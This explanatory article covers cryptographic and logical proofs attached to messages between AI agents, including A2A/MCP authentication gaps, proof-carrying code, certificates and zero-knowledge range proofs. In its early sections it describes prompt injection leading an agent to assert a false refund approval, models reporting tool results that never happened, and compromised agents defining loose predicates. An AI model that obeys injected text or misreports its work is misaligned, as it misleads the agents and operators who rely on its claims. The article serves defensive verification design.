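# Proofs Attached to Messages Between AI Agents: What They Guarantee and What They Do Not

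## What does it mean to attach a proof to a message?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as which tool to call, what to write, or which other program to ask for help. Agents increasingly work in groups, where each agent acts on what the others tell it, usually with no evidence beyond their word. Attaching a proof to a message means sending a statement along with data that the receiver's own software can check, so that the receiver doesn't have to trust the sender about that statement.

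In an example from *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026), agent A, which deals with customers, asks agent B, which makes payments, to refund $120 on order 81. A adds three statements to the request: that alice, a staff member, approved refunds of up to $200 for this order; that the refund tests passed; and that A fetched the order from api.example.com. B then has to decide whether to pay.

### What A2A and MCP carry and authenticate

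Two open protocols standardise how such messages are sent. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects one agent to another. It began at Google and joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects a model to tools and data.

In A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a message has an identifier, a role and one or more parts, each of which holds text, the bytes of a file, a link or structured data. Optional fields tie the message to a task or hold extra information. B can learn only whether the message came from the client's or the server's side of the connection from the role field, and no field holds a signature.

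A2A leaves identity to the underlying web technology. In production, traffic must run over encrypted connections, the server must authenticate every request (by a method such as an API key, an OAuth token or a client certificate), and the client should check the server's certificate. One object in A2A, the Agent Card, may carry its own signature. The card is a file that describes an agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. The signature shows that the card comes from the provider listed on it and that nobody has altered it, but it does not cover anything the agent later writes in a message.

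MCP relies on OAuth 2.1, the web standard that lets a user authorize one program to act for them at another without sharing a password. The Model Context Protocol (2026) requires authorization servers to implement it. The client then presents a short-lived token that works at a single server, as WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) explains. An earlier revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) made all of this optional and applied it at the level of the connection, so programs communicating over a machine's standard input and output took their credentials from the environment instead. A token shows that the client may call the server on the user's behalf, but not whether the client describes its own work accurately. MCP servers can also label their tools as, say, read-only or destructive, but these labels are likewise the server's own description of itself. *Tool Annotations as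 Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) reviews this practice.

Gopalakrishna (2026) writes in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* that both protocols authenticate parties but cannot attest a property of the data. He adds that neither has a slot for a proof. Neither gives a proof an agreed meaning, but an A2A message does have room for one, since he sends his own proofs as an ordinary message part. A2A does not require the receiver to look at the proof. Its specification even advises programs to ignore fields they do not recognise, so a receiver that does not support proofs may silently drop one and carry on. Gopalakrishna proposes that the receiving side refuse any governed request that arrives without the required proof.

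Practitioners have run into the same gap. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter writes that the data company Eon moved three of its specialist agents behind A2A. The protocol carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough about an answer's origin for a second person to check it. She writes that Eon would still choose A2A again. Newer identity standards do not close this gap. The Agent Name Service, for example, ties each agent to an internet domain that its operator controls, but it covers only who the agent is, as It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* points out.

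### Why the sender's signature does not help

Suppose A signs the whole refund request with its own key. B can then be confident that the request came from a holder of A's key and that nobody changed it on the way, and B can later show the signed request to an auditor. But as Ghosh writes, "A lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie." The signature doesn't show whether alice approved anything, because A signed the same statements that are in doubt.

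"Lying" here includes false statements made without malice. A language model takes instructions and data through the same stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in a customer's email, a web page or a tool's output as if its operator had written it. This is called prompt injection. For example, A may state that alice approved the refund because an email instructed A to say so. A may also make a false statement without any attacker, such as reporting that the tests passed when the test tool crashed. Models are known to report tool results that never occurred. The signature verifies in both cases. It also verifies if another process has obtained A's credential and writes in A's name. Once B accepts a false statement, B may pass it on, and every agent further along treats it as a premise.

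Ghosh tested this on 712 false messages of sixteen kinds. Plain A2A accepted all 712, and his models of six deployed protocols, including A2A with signed Agent Cards, accepted between 504 and 712. A2A's result follows from its design, since it does not check content, and Ghosh chose the sixteen kinds of lie while proposing a rival protocol. The figures still illustrate that authentication was meant to solve only a small part of the problem.

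B could instead ask a second language model whether A's message looks right. Gopalakrishna objects that such a model may answer differently from one run to the next, is unreliable on exact numerical checks, and has no bound on its error rate. If it reads the same injected email, it is open to the same attack. His design therefore does not use language models for checking.

### The basic terms

The *sender* is the agent that issues a message, and the *receiver* is the agent that decides whether to act on it. A *claim* is a statement in the message that the receiver may rely on. The refund request contains three claims.

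Programs cannot check ordinary English, so each claim needs a *predicate*, the exact formal condition that a proof shows to hold. For the first claim, the predicate might be that the approval log contains an entry in which alice's account approved a refund request with order = 81 and amount ≤ 20000 (in cents). *Evidence* is whatever the sender attaches for a program to check against the predicate. The *checker* is the deterministic program that B uses to accept or reject the evidence.

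Someone other than A should write the predicate. Gopalakrishna notes that if agents could define their own predicates, a compromised agent would register a condition so loose that anything satisfies it, such as a cap of 2³¹, and then produce a valid proof that it complied. In his system, a governance team writes and signs the predicates.

A checker needs two properties to be useful. Gopalakrishna gives their standard definitions for cryptographic proofs, which adapt readily to evidence in general. C(p, e) denotes the checker's answer on predicate p and evidence e.

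- *Soundness*: if p is false, then whatever evidence e a cheating sender produces, the probability that C(p, e) = accept is at most ε.
- *Completeness*: if p is true and the sender follows the rules, the probability that C(p, e) = accept is at least 1 − ε.

Here ε is negligible, meaning it shrinks so fast as keys grow longer that an attacker gains nothing by trying. The chance comes from the random choices used to generate keys and proofs; the checker always returns the same answer for the same input. B needs both properties, because a checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound but would never let a customer get a refund.

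Soundness always depends on a *trusted base*, the parts (keys, checker, signer, hardware) that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For alice's approval, the trusted base includes the service that recorded her answer, the key with which that service signs, whatever confirmed that the person answering was alice, and B's own checker. The purpose of the proof is to keep A out of the trusted base, so A must be unable to write to the approval log or use the service's key. Operators arrange this by running the service under a different user account, on a different machine or in a separate trust domain.

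### Three kinds of evidence

A *logical proof* is a derivation from stated assumptions by fixed rules. Finding one may be hard, but a small program can check it step by step. Suppose company policy allows a refund on an order if a staff member has approved that order up to some limit and the refund does not exceed the limit. A can send the derivation: alice is staff, she approved order 81 up to 20000 cents, 12000 is no more than 20000, so policy allows this refund. In proof-carrying code, an earlier use of this idea, the supplier of a program ships a proof that the program is safe to run. The derivation does not establish its own assumptions, so B still needs a reason to accept that alice approved the order.

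A *cryptographic proof* is data that convinces a checker, with negligible probability of error, that a committed value or a computation satisfies a predicate. It is useful when A holds information that B should not see. Suppose the customer's purchases are confidential, and B needs to know only that the order's value is below a ceiling. A sends a *commitment*, which is a short value that fixes the hidden figure so that A cannot change it later, along with a proof that this figure is below the ceiling. If the proof reveals nothing beyond that fact, it is a *zero-knowledge proof*. In Gopalakrishna's example, a trading agent shows a risk agent that a client's order is within the client's limit, and the amount never leaves the trading side.

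The third kind, the *signed record*, is an entry about an event, written and signed by a party other than the sending agent. It suits all three claims in the refund request because each is about something that happened. The approval service can record what alice approved, a separate test runner can record the test results, and a network proxy can record the host that A contacted. A only forwards the entries. Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, uses signed records, and despite the name, its "proofs" are not formal derivations of the claim. Hardware can provide a related kind of evidence called *attestation*, a signed statement about which program ran inside a protected part of a machine.

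These kinds of proof work well together. A signed record of alice's approval can supply the assumption that the policy derivation needs, and Gopalakrishna combines an attestation with a zero-knowledge proof so that B also learns which program read the hidden figure.

### Seven properties of a message

People tend to use "verified" to mean several different things. The table lists seven properties that B might want the refund request to have, each with an example of a message that has that property but lacks the next one down.

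| Property | Meaning | A case where it holds and the next fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Nobody changed the message on its way. | Another process writes the request and puts A's name on it. The text reaches B exactly as that process wrote it. |
| From the named sender | The agent that the message names did send it. | A sends the request, but gives the amount as the text "120" where the format requires a whole number of cents. |
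| Well formed | The message follows the agreed format, so that all programs read it alike. | Every field is in order, but the approval record that A attaches concerns order 18. |
| Valid | The evidence passes the checker for the stated predicate. | A attaches a genuine record of a test run that passed. Someone has since changed the refund code, and the tests now fail. |
| True | The claims are correct. | All three claims are correct, but A misread the test output as a failure and wrote "passed" to get the refund through. |
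| Sincere | The sender believes what it asserts. | A believes its three claims, which are correct. It wants the refund because an injected instruction told it to move money to a fraudster. |
| Well intended | The sender's aim serves the people it is supposed to work for. | (Last in the list.) A wants to help the customer, whose complaint was about a different order. |

The fourth row depends on how B reads the claim. "The refund tests passed" is true of a past test run. But B wants to know about the code that will handle this refund, and if the claim is about that code, it is false, even though the evidence does show that a test run passed. Ghosh counts such messages as lies in his benchmark.

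Encryption, signatures and a strict parser handle the first three properties, though a signature identifies only a key, so anyone who steals A's key can pass for A. The checker decides the fourth property but not the remaining three. A passed check supports a claim to the extent that the predicate captures the claim and the trusted base has worked. Ghosh lists the agent's intentions and the current state of affairs among the things his protocol does not establish, and Gopalakrishna warns that a range proof concerns the committed figure, which may differ from the one in the company's order database.

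A message can also have a later property without having the earlier ones. If alice approved the refund by telephone and no system recorded it, A's claim is true, but A has no evidence that would make the message valid. A model that reports a hallucinated test result may be sincere, in whatever sense a model believes anything, but the report is wrong.

### One message, or the whole agent

A proof attached to a message is checked for that one message when it arrives. Other research tries to verify an agent's behaviour over a whole conversation, or a protocol before anyone runs it. Verifying the refund protocol in advance would mean showing that no possible sequence of messages ends in a payment without an approval. B's check of A's request covers only that request, so A could still send a false one a minute later.

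Conversations lie somewhere in between. *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) proposes translating everything an agent asserts in a dialogue into logical formulas, adding the rules of the dialogue and the required behaviour, and testing whether the combination yields a contradiction. Verification fails if, for example, an agent asserts in one turn that q follows from p and in another that r follows from q, while the requirements forbid r to follow from p. Each assertion may look fine by itself, so checking messages one at a time could miss the conflict. The paper reports no experiments, and it names the translation of a model's loose prose into formulas as an open problem. It also explains that advance guarantees are hard to get for these agents because a language model contains no explicit list of beliefs or commitments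 for a verifier to inspect, and good behaviour so far does not ensure good behaviour in the next turn.

B is in an even worse position because it usually cannot look inside A at all. One of A2A's principles is that agents cooperate without sharing their internal reasoning, plans or tools. B can still check attached evidence without this access, even if it has never dealt with A and doesn't know which model A runs, provided that B already has the predicate, the checker and any public keys the evidence requires.

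## How does a receiver check a logical proof it did not write?

To check a logical proof, a program confirms that each step follows from earlier steps by a permitted rule and that the last step is the statement being proved. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) used this kind of check to build *proof-carrying code*, which lets one program run code from another program it does not trust.

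The receiver in their work was an operating-system kernel, the program that controls a computer's memory and devices. The sender was an application that supplied some of its own code to run inside the kernel. Code runs fast there, but a mistake in it can corrupt the data of every other program on the machine.

### How proof-carrying code works

The receiver first publishes a *safety policy* with three parts. The first is a *precondition*, which is what the receiver guarantees when it starts the foreign code, such as which memory addresses the code may use. The second is a list of the axioms and inference rules that a proof may use. The third is a program called a *verification-condition generator*, which turns a piece of code into a logical formula that is provable only if the code is safe.

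Necula and Lee illustrate this with a kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each process. An entry consists of a tag followed by a data word. A process may read both parts of its own entry, but it may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. Let r be the address of the tag, so that the data word is at r + 8. Let rd(x) mean that address x is safe to read, wr(x) that it is safe to write, and mem(x) the content of memory at x. The precondition is then, apart from a clause saying that r fits into a 64-bit register:

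rd(r) ∧ rd(r + 8) ∧ (mem(r) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r + 8))

Suppose a process supplies seven machine instructions that add 1 to the data word if the tag allows it. The generator works backwards from the last instruction. Where an instruction reads address x, the generator adds the requirement rd(x); where one writes to x, it adds wr(x); and at a branch it adds a requirement for each outcome. The result, lightly simplified, is that for every r and every state of memory the precondition must imply

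rd(r + 8) ∧ rd(r + 8 − 8) ∧ (mem(r + 8 − 8) ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r + 8))

The expression r + 8 − 8 appears because the code adds 8 to r and then subtracts 8 to reach the tag. To finish the proof, the sender must show that r + 8 − 8 = r. This is obvious for ordinary integers, but sums in a 64-bit register wrap around at 2⁶⁴, so the policy's rule for this step also requires r to be a valid register value. The precondition includes that fact.

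The sender attaches a written proof to the code. The receiver runs the generator on the code it received and checks that the proof establishes the resulting formula. Necula notes in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the sender computes the formula to prove it, and the receiver also computes it to know what the proof should establish. If the receiver took the formula from the sender, a dishonest sender could attach a valid proof of an irrelevant formula.

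This check also protects against tampering without cryptographic keys. If somebody alters the code, its formula will usually change and the old proof will no longer fit. If somebody alters both the code and the proof and the check still passes, the new code is safe too. A signature would not give that assurance, just as it did not for the signed refund request. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* describes a real case in which a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and slipped in a vulnerability that appeared only in particular circumstances related to bitcoin.

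The checker can be very small. Necula and Lee's took about five pages of C. They write proofs in a typed language, the Edinburgh Logical Framework, in which each formula corresponds to a type and each proof of that formula is an expression of that type. For example, the rule for "and" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of R and returns a proof of P ∧ R. If the sender supplies a proof of something instead of R, the types do not match. Checking a proof is therefore type checking, which compilers use to catch errors such as adding a number to a piece of text. The same checker works for other policies if the receiver changes the list of rules.

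The receiver has to trust the generator and the axioms as well as the checker, and a single false axiom can make every formula provable. Necula admits that he chose the rules for arithmetic "a bit haphazardly", adding more as he needed them. Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues address part of this problem with a framework, built in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, that includes a machine-checked proof that the generator is sound. They tried it on a simple assembly language with a policy against arithmetic overflow.

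### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small routines that select which incoming network packets an application receives. The kernel runs a filter on every packet, so speed matters. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also forbade backward jumps, which guarantees that the filter finishes, and it protected certain registers.

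They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor and measured how long the receiver took to check each proof.

| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Size including proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| 2 | IP packets from a given network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets exchanged between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
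| 4 | TCP packets for a given port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

Their theorem prover, which they call a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof without help. Finding a proof therefore took the sender thousands of times as long as checking it took the receiver. Sometimes the prover could not find a proof until a programmer added a new fact about arithmetic.

Necula and Lee then ran the filters on a recording of 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. The filters with proofs ran about ten times faster than the BSD Packet Filter, the usual approach at the time, which interprets each filter and checks every memory access at run time. They were about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts safety checks into the code before it runs, and they were also faster than filters written in a safe subset of the language Modula-3. For filter 4, the faster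 running time made up for the time spent checking the proof after 1,200 packets compared with the BSD Packet Filter, and after 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets per second, that is about one second and half a minute, respectively.

The speed advantage comes from checking once and then running the same code many times. An agent often acts on a message only once, so it would gain little speed. The receiver can still rely on the result without relying on the sender.

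The packet filters were also easy cases because they had no loops. A proof about a loop needs an *invariant*, a condition that holds each time the loop repeats, and finding one is hard to automate. Necula and Lee had to write the invariants by hand to prove that a 39-instruction checksum routine was safe. In general, no algorithm can decide whether a formula of this kind has a proof, and a proof can be exponentially longer than the program. The sender can sometimes avoid a difficult proof by adding a run-time check to the code, such as a test that an index is within an array's bounds, which makes the required property easy to prove.

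Compilers can take over much of this work, since a compiler for a safe language already has the information needed to show why its output is safe. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) demonstrated a compiler that translates Java bytecode into machine code and produces a proof that the machine code obeys Java's typing rules.

By 1998, the inventors of the method had applied it to mobile agents, which at the time meant programs that travel to another machine and run there. Besides memory safety, they considered rules about which data an agent may access, limits on the resources it may use, and the protection of abstract data types. One such type is the file descriptor, a number that stands for an open file. A program that adds 1 to this number may gain access to somebody else's file, although each instruction looks harmless.

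### A delivery schedule with a proof

The procedure also works for statements that are not about code. Suppose agent A plans deliveries for a van and sends agent B this schedule, with the claim that no two jobs overlap.

| Job | Start | End | Start in minutes after midnight | End in minutes after midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9:00 | 9:40 | 540 | 580 |
| 2 | 10:30 | 11:15 | 630 | 675 |
| 3 | 9:40 | 10:20 | 580 | 620 |
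| 4 | 11:20 | 12:00 | 680 | 720 |

Write sᵢ for the start of job i and eᵢ for its end. The predicate is that for every two different jobs i and j,

eᵢ ≤ sⱼ or eⱼ ≤ sᵢ.

In other words, one of the two jobs ends before or exactly when the other starts. Four jobs make six pairs. B's policy allows three kinds of step. A *comparison* is an inequality between two times in the schedule, which B confirms by looking up the numbers. A *chain* joins inequalities, so that a ≤ b and b ≤ c give a ≤ c. The *final step* lists one inequality for each pair of jobs and concludes that the predicate holds. A sends the following proof.

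| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | e₁ ≤ s₃ | Comparison, 580 ≤ 580 |
| 2 | e₃ ≤ s₂ | Comparison, 620 ≤ 630 |
| 3 | e₂ ≤ s₄ | Comparison, 675 ≤ 680 |
| 4 | s₃ ≤ e₃ | Comparison, 580 ≤ 620 |
| 5 | s₂ ≤ e₂ | Comparison, 630 ≤ 675 |
| 6 | e₁ ≤ s₂ | Chain of lines 1, 4 and 2 |
| 7 | e₃ ≤ s₄ | Chain of lines 2, 5 and 3 |
| 8 | e₁ ≤ s₄ | Chain of lines 6, 5 and 3 |
| 9 | No two jobs overlap | Final step from lines 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 |

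B's checker does the following:

1. It reads the jobs from the schedule that B will actually use and builds the predicate from them, with its six pairs.
2. It goes through the proof line by line. For a comparison, it looks up both times. For a chain, it confirms that the cited lines come earlier and that each one begins where the previous one ends.
3. It confirms that the last line covers all six pairs in the predicate it built.

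If A moves the start of job 2 to 10:15, line 2 requires 620 ≤ 615, which is false, so the checker rejects the message. If A leaves job 4 out of the proof, the last line covers only three of the six pairs, and the checker rejects that too. The checker accepts references only to earlier lines, so it also rejects a proof in which a line depends on itself.

B doesn't need this proof because it has the schedule. It could sort the jobs by start time and compare each job with the next, which takes three comparisons. For 1,000 jobs, it would make 999 comparisons after sorting, rather than one for each of the 499,500 pairs. A receiver that has all the data and can compute the predicate quickly should compute it instead of checking a proof.

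A proof becomes useful when the claim covers more cases than B could try. Suppose A sends the scheduling program itself and claims that it never produces an overlap, whatever orders come in. A short argument can cover every possible list of orders. Say the program keeps a variable f, the time at which the van is next free. The invariant is that the jobs placed so far do not overlap and all end by f. The program starts each new job at f or later and then sets f to the end of that job, so the invariant still holds after each step. A can write this argument as a formal proof in a language such as Lean or Dafny, and B can check it once for all future schedules.

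### When a certificate is enough

B can easily check that no two jobs overlap because A has already found the schedule. Finding one can be much harder, especially if each customer accepts deliveries only within a certain window. Twenty jobs can go in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. Good software skips most of them, but no known method is fast on every instance of this problem. To check a finished schedule of twenty jobs, B only needs to make 19 comparisons between neighbouring jobs and test each job against its window.

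If A claims that some schedule fits, the schedule is the evidence, called a *certificate*. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of the problems that have certificates. A problem belongs to the class NP if there is a fast checking algorithm V such that the answer for an input x is yes exactly when some certificate w exists for which V(x, w) accepts. The length of w must be at most a fixed polynomial in the length of x. For a logical formula with true-or-false variables, the certificate can be an assignment of values that makes the formula true, and for the claim that a route of under 30 km exists, it is the route.

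Claims that something does *not* exist are often harder to check. One failed search doesn't show that no schedule fits, since A may have searched badly. When a program that searches for satisfying assignments finds that none exists, it can record a proof in a format called DRAT, and a separate checker can verify that proof. These proofs may be enormous, and some problems may have no short proof.

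Some negative claims do have simple certificates. Suppose A claims that no route from the depot to a customer is shorter than 30 km. A can send a number d for every junction on the map, with d = 0 at the depot and d = 30 at the customer. B checks that along every road, in each permitted direction, d rises by no more than the road's length in km. Since d rises from 0 to 30 along any route from the depot to the customer, every such route must be at least 30 km long. B needs to look at each road only once, no matter how many routes there are.

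When no short certificate is known, the receiver may still be able to check a claim by questioning the sender. In an *interactive proof*, the receiver asks random questions that the sender could reliably answer only if the claim were true. In an example from Shu and colleagues, A claims that two networks are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. B secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the names of its points and asks A which one it was. If the networks differ, A can always tell, given enough computing power, but if they are the same network under different names, A can only guess and will be right half the time. After 23 rounds, the chance that A has guessed correctly every time is 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. B must keep its choices secret and exchange several messages with A, so A cannot simply attach such a proof to a single message.

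### Why a language model may write the proof

Language models make mistakes in proofs and sometimes cite lemmas that do not exist. Soundness protects the receiver from these errors because it covers any evidence from any sender. The checker rejects a bad step whether it is malicious or accidental. An unreliable prover harms only completeness, because A may fail to prove a true claim, and B then rejects a message it could have accepted.

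This holds only if the model cannot influence what counts as a proof. As before, B has to take the predicate from its own policy, not from the model. B also has to reject proofs that add axioms or leave gaps. In Lean, for example, an author can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished part of a proof, and Lean processes the rest of the file with only a warning. The checker also has to run where the sending agent can't edit it or its result.

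*ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to write security proofs for cryptographic schemes, and the proof assistant EasyCrypt checks them. A human expert first writes the specification, which defines the scheme and what would make it secure. An agent then splits the main theorem into smaller lemmas, and other agents try to prove each lemma step by step. If an attempt fails, the first agent revises or splits the lemma.

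Ma and colleagues found that agents working directly with EasyCrypt failed in recurring ways. Some expanded a procedure into its individual instructions because this looked like progress, and could then no longer apply lemmas about the whole procedure. Others chose a lemma because its name resembled something in the goal, and some had the right lemma but gave up after a few syntax errors. ShannonProver therefore uses an ordinary program to find which lemmas apply at each step and fill in the details that the current proof state determines. Another program monitors several attempts in parallel, stops those that make no progress and records dead ends.

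Given the specification and the main theorem, ShannonProver completed proofs for two widely used encryption schemes, taking 2 hours for MEE-CBC and about 5 for ChaCha20-Poly1305. Experts had spent a few person-weeks on the original MEE-CBC proof and an estimated few person-months on the other, for which nobody recorded the actual effort. Their work had already shown that both theorems were provable, but an agent with a new claim would not know whether it could be proved. The trusted base is also larger than in Necula and Lee's system, because EasyCrypt passes some of the lowest-level steps to automatic solvers, and a bug in a solver could let a false step through.

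Shu and colleagues measured more broadly how well agents produce evidence that a fixed checker accepts. Their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 test cases. In 36, the agent must find a certificate and submit it in one go. In 40, it must complete an interactive proof over several rounds. The other 24 use Lean, Dafny or DRAT. Each test generates a fresh instance of the problem, and the agent passes only if it stays within its time and tool limits and the checker accepts its evidence.

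The benchmark was run on ten models and repeated in full three times with two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 cases on average and GPT-5.6 Terra about 41.

| Type of task | Cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Interactive proof | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| Lean, Dafny or DRAT | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |

An agent can know why its claim is true and still send evidence that the receiver rejects. In a closer look at the interactive cases, Sol found the right method but still failed in eight cases, and Terra did so in seven. Sol made mistakes in following the protocol or using the tools in 17.5% of its runs, and Terra in 45%. The scores do not measure how often agents would fail on everyday claims, because Shu and colleagues kept only cases that at least one weaker model had failed and that Sol could solve when shown the reference solution.

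*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and a co-author, 2025) presents a prototype in which agents repair data pipelines, the chains of programs that move and transform a company's data. The agents' changes must pass correctness checks inspired by proof-carrying code before they reach the live data, so the operator does not have to trust the agents.

One can also train a model to supply a proof with each answer. Amit and others introduced such *self-proving models* in 2024 in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. The model learns from proofs that a fixed verifier accepted, or from the verifier's verdicts on the model's own attempts. Suppose the task is to find the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, and the model answers 6 and supplies the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier confirms that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that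 divides both 84 and 30 must therefore also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

Such a model may still fail to prove some of its answers, and training can only make this rarer. But the verifier's guarantee applies to every answer it accepts, even on inputs unlike any in the training data, whereas a test score of, say, 99% does not identify which answers fall in the other 1%.

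## How can an agent prove a claim about hidden data or a computation?

An agent can prove something about data the receiver never sees by sending a commitment together with a zero-knowledge proof. The same approach works for long computations, so an agent can show which model wrote a text without revealing the model.

In the earlier example, agent A requests a refund of $120 on order 81, and agent B pays it. Suppose a control agent must first confirm that each refund is at most $200, but the company doesn't want the control agent to learn the amounts. Agent A then has to prove that the refund is within the limit without revealing the amount.

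### Committing to the amount

A could fix the amount by sending its hash, a short fingerprint that any program can compute from the data but nobody can feasibly reverse. But the control agent could still discover the amount by hashing every number from 1 to 200 and seeing which one matches. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a random number.

Gopalakrishna uses the Pedersen commitment,

C = vG + rH

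where v is the hidden amount and r is a random number with more than 70 digits. G and H are two public points on an elliptic curve. Adding two points on such a curve gives another point, and vG means G added to itself v times. The multiples of G repeat after q steps, where q is a prime that also has more than 70 digits, so v and r count modulo q, as hours count modulo 12 on a clock. To keep the numbers small, let r = 37. A then computes C = 120G + 37H, sends the point C, and keeps 120 and 37 to itself.

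C hides the amount completely. For any other amount, say 90, there is some value of r that gives exactly the same point, so C fits every amount equally well. C also binds A to its choice. Suppose A found a second amount v′ and a second random number r′ for the same C. Then

vG + rH = v′G + r′H, and therefore H = ((v − v′) / (r′ − r)) G.

A would then know which multiple of G the point H is. Finding this multiple is the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a feasible way to solve it for numbers this large on an ordinary computer. The system's designers must therefore choose H so that they don't know the multiple either, for example by deriving H from the hash of a public text.

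### Proving that 120 is at most 200

Anyone can add and subtract Pedersen commitments without knowing what they contain. The control agent knows the cap and C, so it computes

D = 200G − C = 80G − 37H.

D is a commitment to 200 − v, which is 80 here, although the control agent doesn't know that value. The control agent derives D itself, so A can't substitute a more convenient commitment.

A now proves that C and D contain numbers v and d, each from 0 to 255, the range that fits in 8 bits. Because of how the control agent computed D, v + d equals 200 modulo q. The sum is at most 510, far too small to wrap around at q, so v + d also equals 200 in ordinary arithmetic. Since d is not negative, v is at most 200.

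The control agent needs both range proofs. If the amount were 250, d would be −50, which is the very large number q − 50 modulo q, and A could not prove that it fits in 8 bits. If A committed to −5, d would be 205, which does fit, so only the proof about C rules out a negative refund.

To prove that C contains an 8-bit number, A writes 120 in binary as 01111000 and commits to each digit separately. The commitment to bᵢ, the digit that stands for 2ⁱ, is Cᵢ = bᵢG + rᵢH. A chooses the random numbers rᵢ so that the sum of all 2ⁱrᵢ is 37, which lets the control agent confirm that the sum of all 2ⁱCᵢ equals C. A still has to show that each digit is 0 or 1. If bᵢ is 0, then Cᵢ = rᵢH, and if bᵢ is 1, then Cᵢ − G = rᵢH. A must therefore prove that it knows which multiple of H equals one of the two points, Cᵢ or Cᵢ − G, without revealing which point it is.

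This is based on Schnorr's protocol for proving that one knows a secret number. Gopalakrishna illustrates it with small numbers, using powers instead of multiples of points. The secret is x = 7, and the public value is y = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13.

1. A picks a random w = 3 and sends a = 2³ = 8.
2. The checker picks a random challenge e = 5.
3. A sends z = w + ex = 3 + 35 = 38. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so A can reduce this to z = 5.
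4. The checker confirms that 2ᶻ = a × yᵉ modulo 23. The left side is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. The right side is 8 × 13⁵, which also leaves 9.

Anyone who could answer two different challenges e and e′ for the same a could compute the secret as (z − z′) / (e − e′). Someone who doesn't know the secret can therefore prepare for only one challenge and will be caught 10 times out of 11. With numbers of realistic size, the chance of guessing the challenge is negligible.

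The exchange reveals nothing about the secret, because anyone can write a record of it without knowing the secret. They can pick e = 5 and z = 5 first, then solve the equation for a, which gives 8. A real exchange is convincing only because A must send a before seeing e.

For each binary digit, A runs this protocol on both points at once, and the control agent sends a single challenge that A may split into two parts. A chooses one part in advance, which lets it fake the exchange for the point whose multiple it doesn't know. Subtracting that part from the challenge gives the other part, which A has to answer honestly. The two exchanges look alike, so the control agent learns only that the digit is 0 or 1. Bulletproofs, a newer method, prove the same range with much less data. Gopalakrishna implemented both and recommends Bulletproofs, which take only milliseconds.

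The receiver still learns whether the predicate is true. If the control agent could choose the cap freely, it could ask whether the amount is at most 127, then at most 63 or 191 depending on the first answer, and so on, and learn the exact amount after eight answers. The company should therefore fix the caps itself.

### Tying the proof to one request

In Schnorr's protocol, A can't finish the proof until the checker replies with a challenge. To attach the whole proof to one message, A can compute the challenge itself by hashing the statement and the values it has sent so far. This technique, called the Fiat–Shamir transform, is safe because A can't predict the hash until it has fixed the value a. It wouldn't work for the interactive proof about two networks in the previous section, because the receiver in that proof has to keep its random choices secret.

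The hash can also cover the details of the request. In Gopalakrishna's system these include:

- a nonce, which is a random number that the checker issues for this request
- the action, such as the refund on order 81
- the identities of the sender and the receiver
- the name and version of the predicate

The checker recomputes the challenge from the request it received. If A attaches the same proof to order 82, the checker gets a different challenge, and the equation in step 4 no longer holds. The proof also fails if someone forwards it to another receiver, or if the company lowers the cap to $150 and publishes a new version of the predicate. The checker has to remember which nonces have been used, or A could submit the identical request twice and collect two refunds. If the programmer leaves a detail out of the hash, an attacker can change it without invalidating the proof.

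### The Proof Gateway and its tests

Gopalakrishna combined these pieces in the Zero-Knowledge Proof Gateway, which he released in August 2026. A registry holds predicates signed by the governance team, and the gateway rechecks the signature each time it reads a predicate. A separate prover program runs next to the data. The gateway issues the nonce, checks the proof and records the result in a log where each entry includes a hash of the previous one. If someone edits an old entry, the later hashes no longer match unless they also rewrite the rest of the log.

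In Gopalakrishna's example of the trading agent and the risk agent, the client's limit is $10 million and the order is worth $7.35 million. The trading agent sends a data structure called zk-attach/v0, which holds the commitment, the proof, the predicate's name and version, and the details of the request. The agent sends it with an MCP tool call or as a part of an A2A message. The amount appears in neither the message nor the log. Gopalakrishna relates this to the EU's data protection law, which limits personal data to what a purpose requires. The EU's rules for its digital identity wallet name zero-knowledge proofs as a way to meet such limits, for instance when people prove they are over 18 without giving their date of birth.

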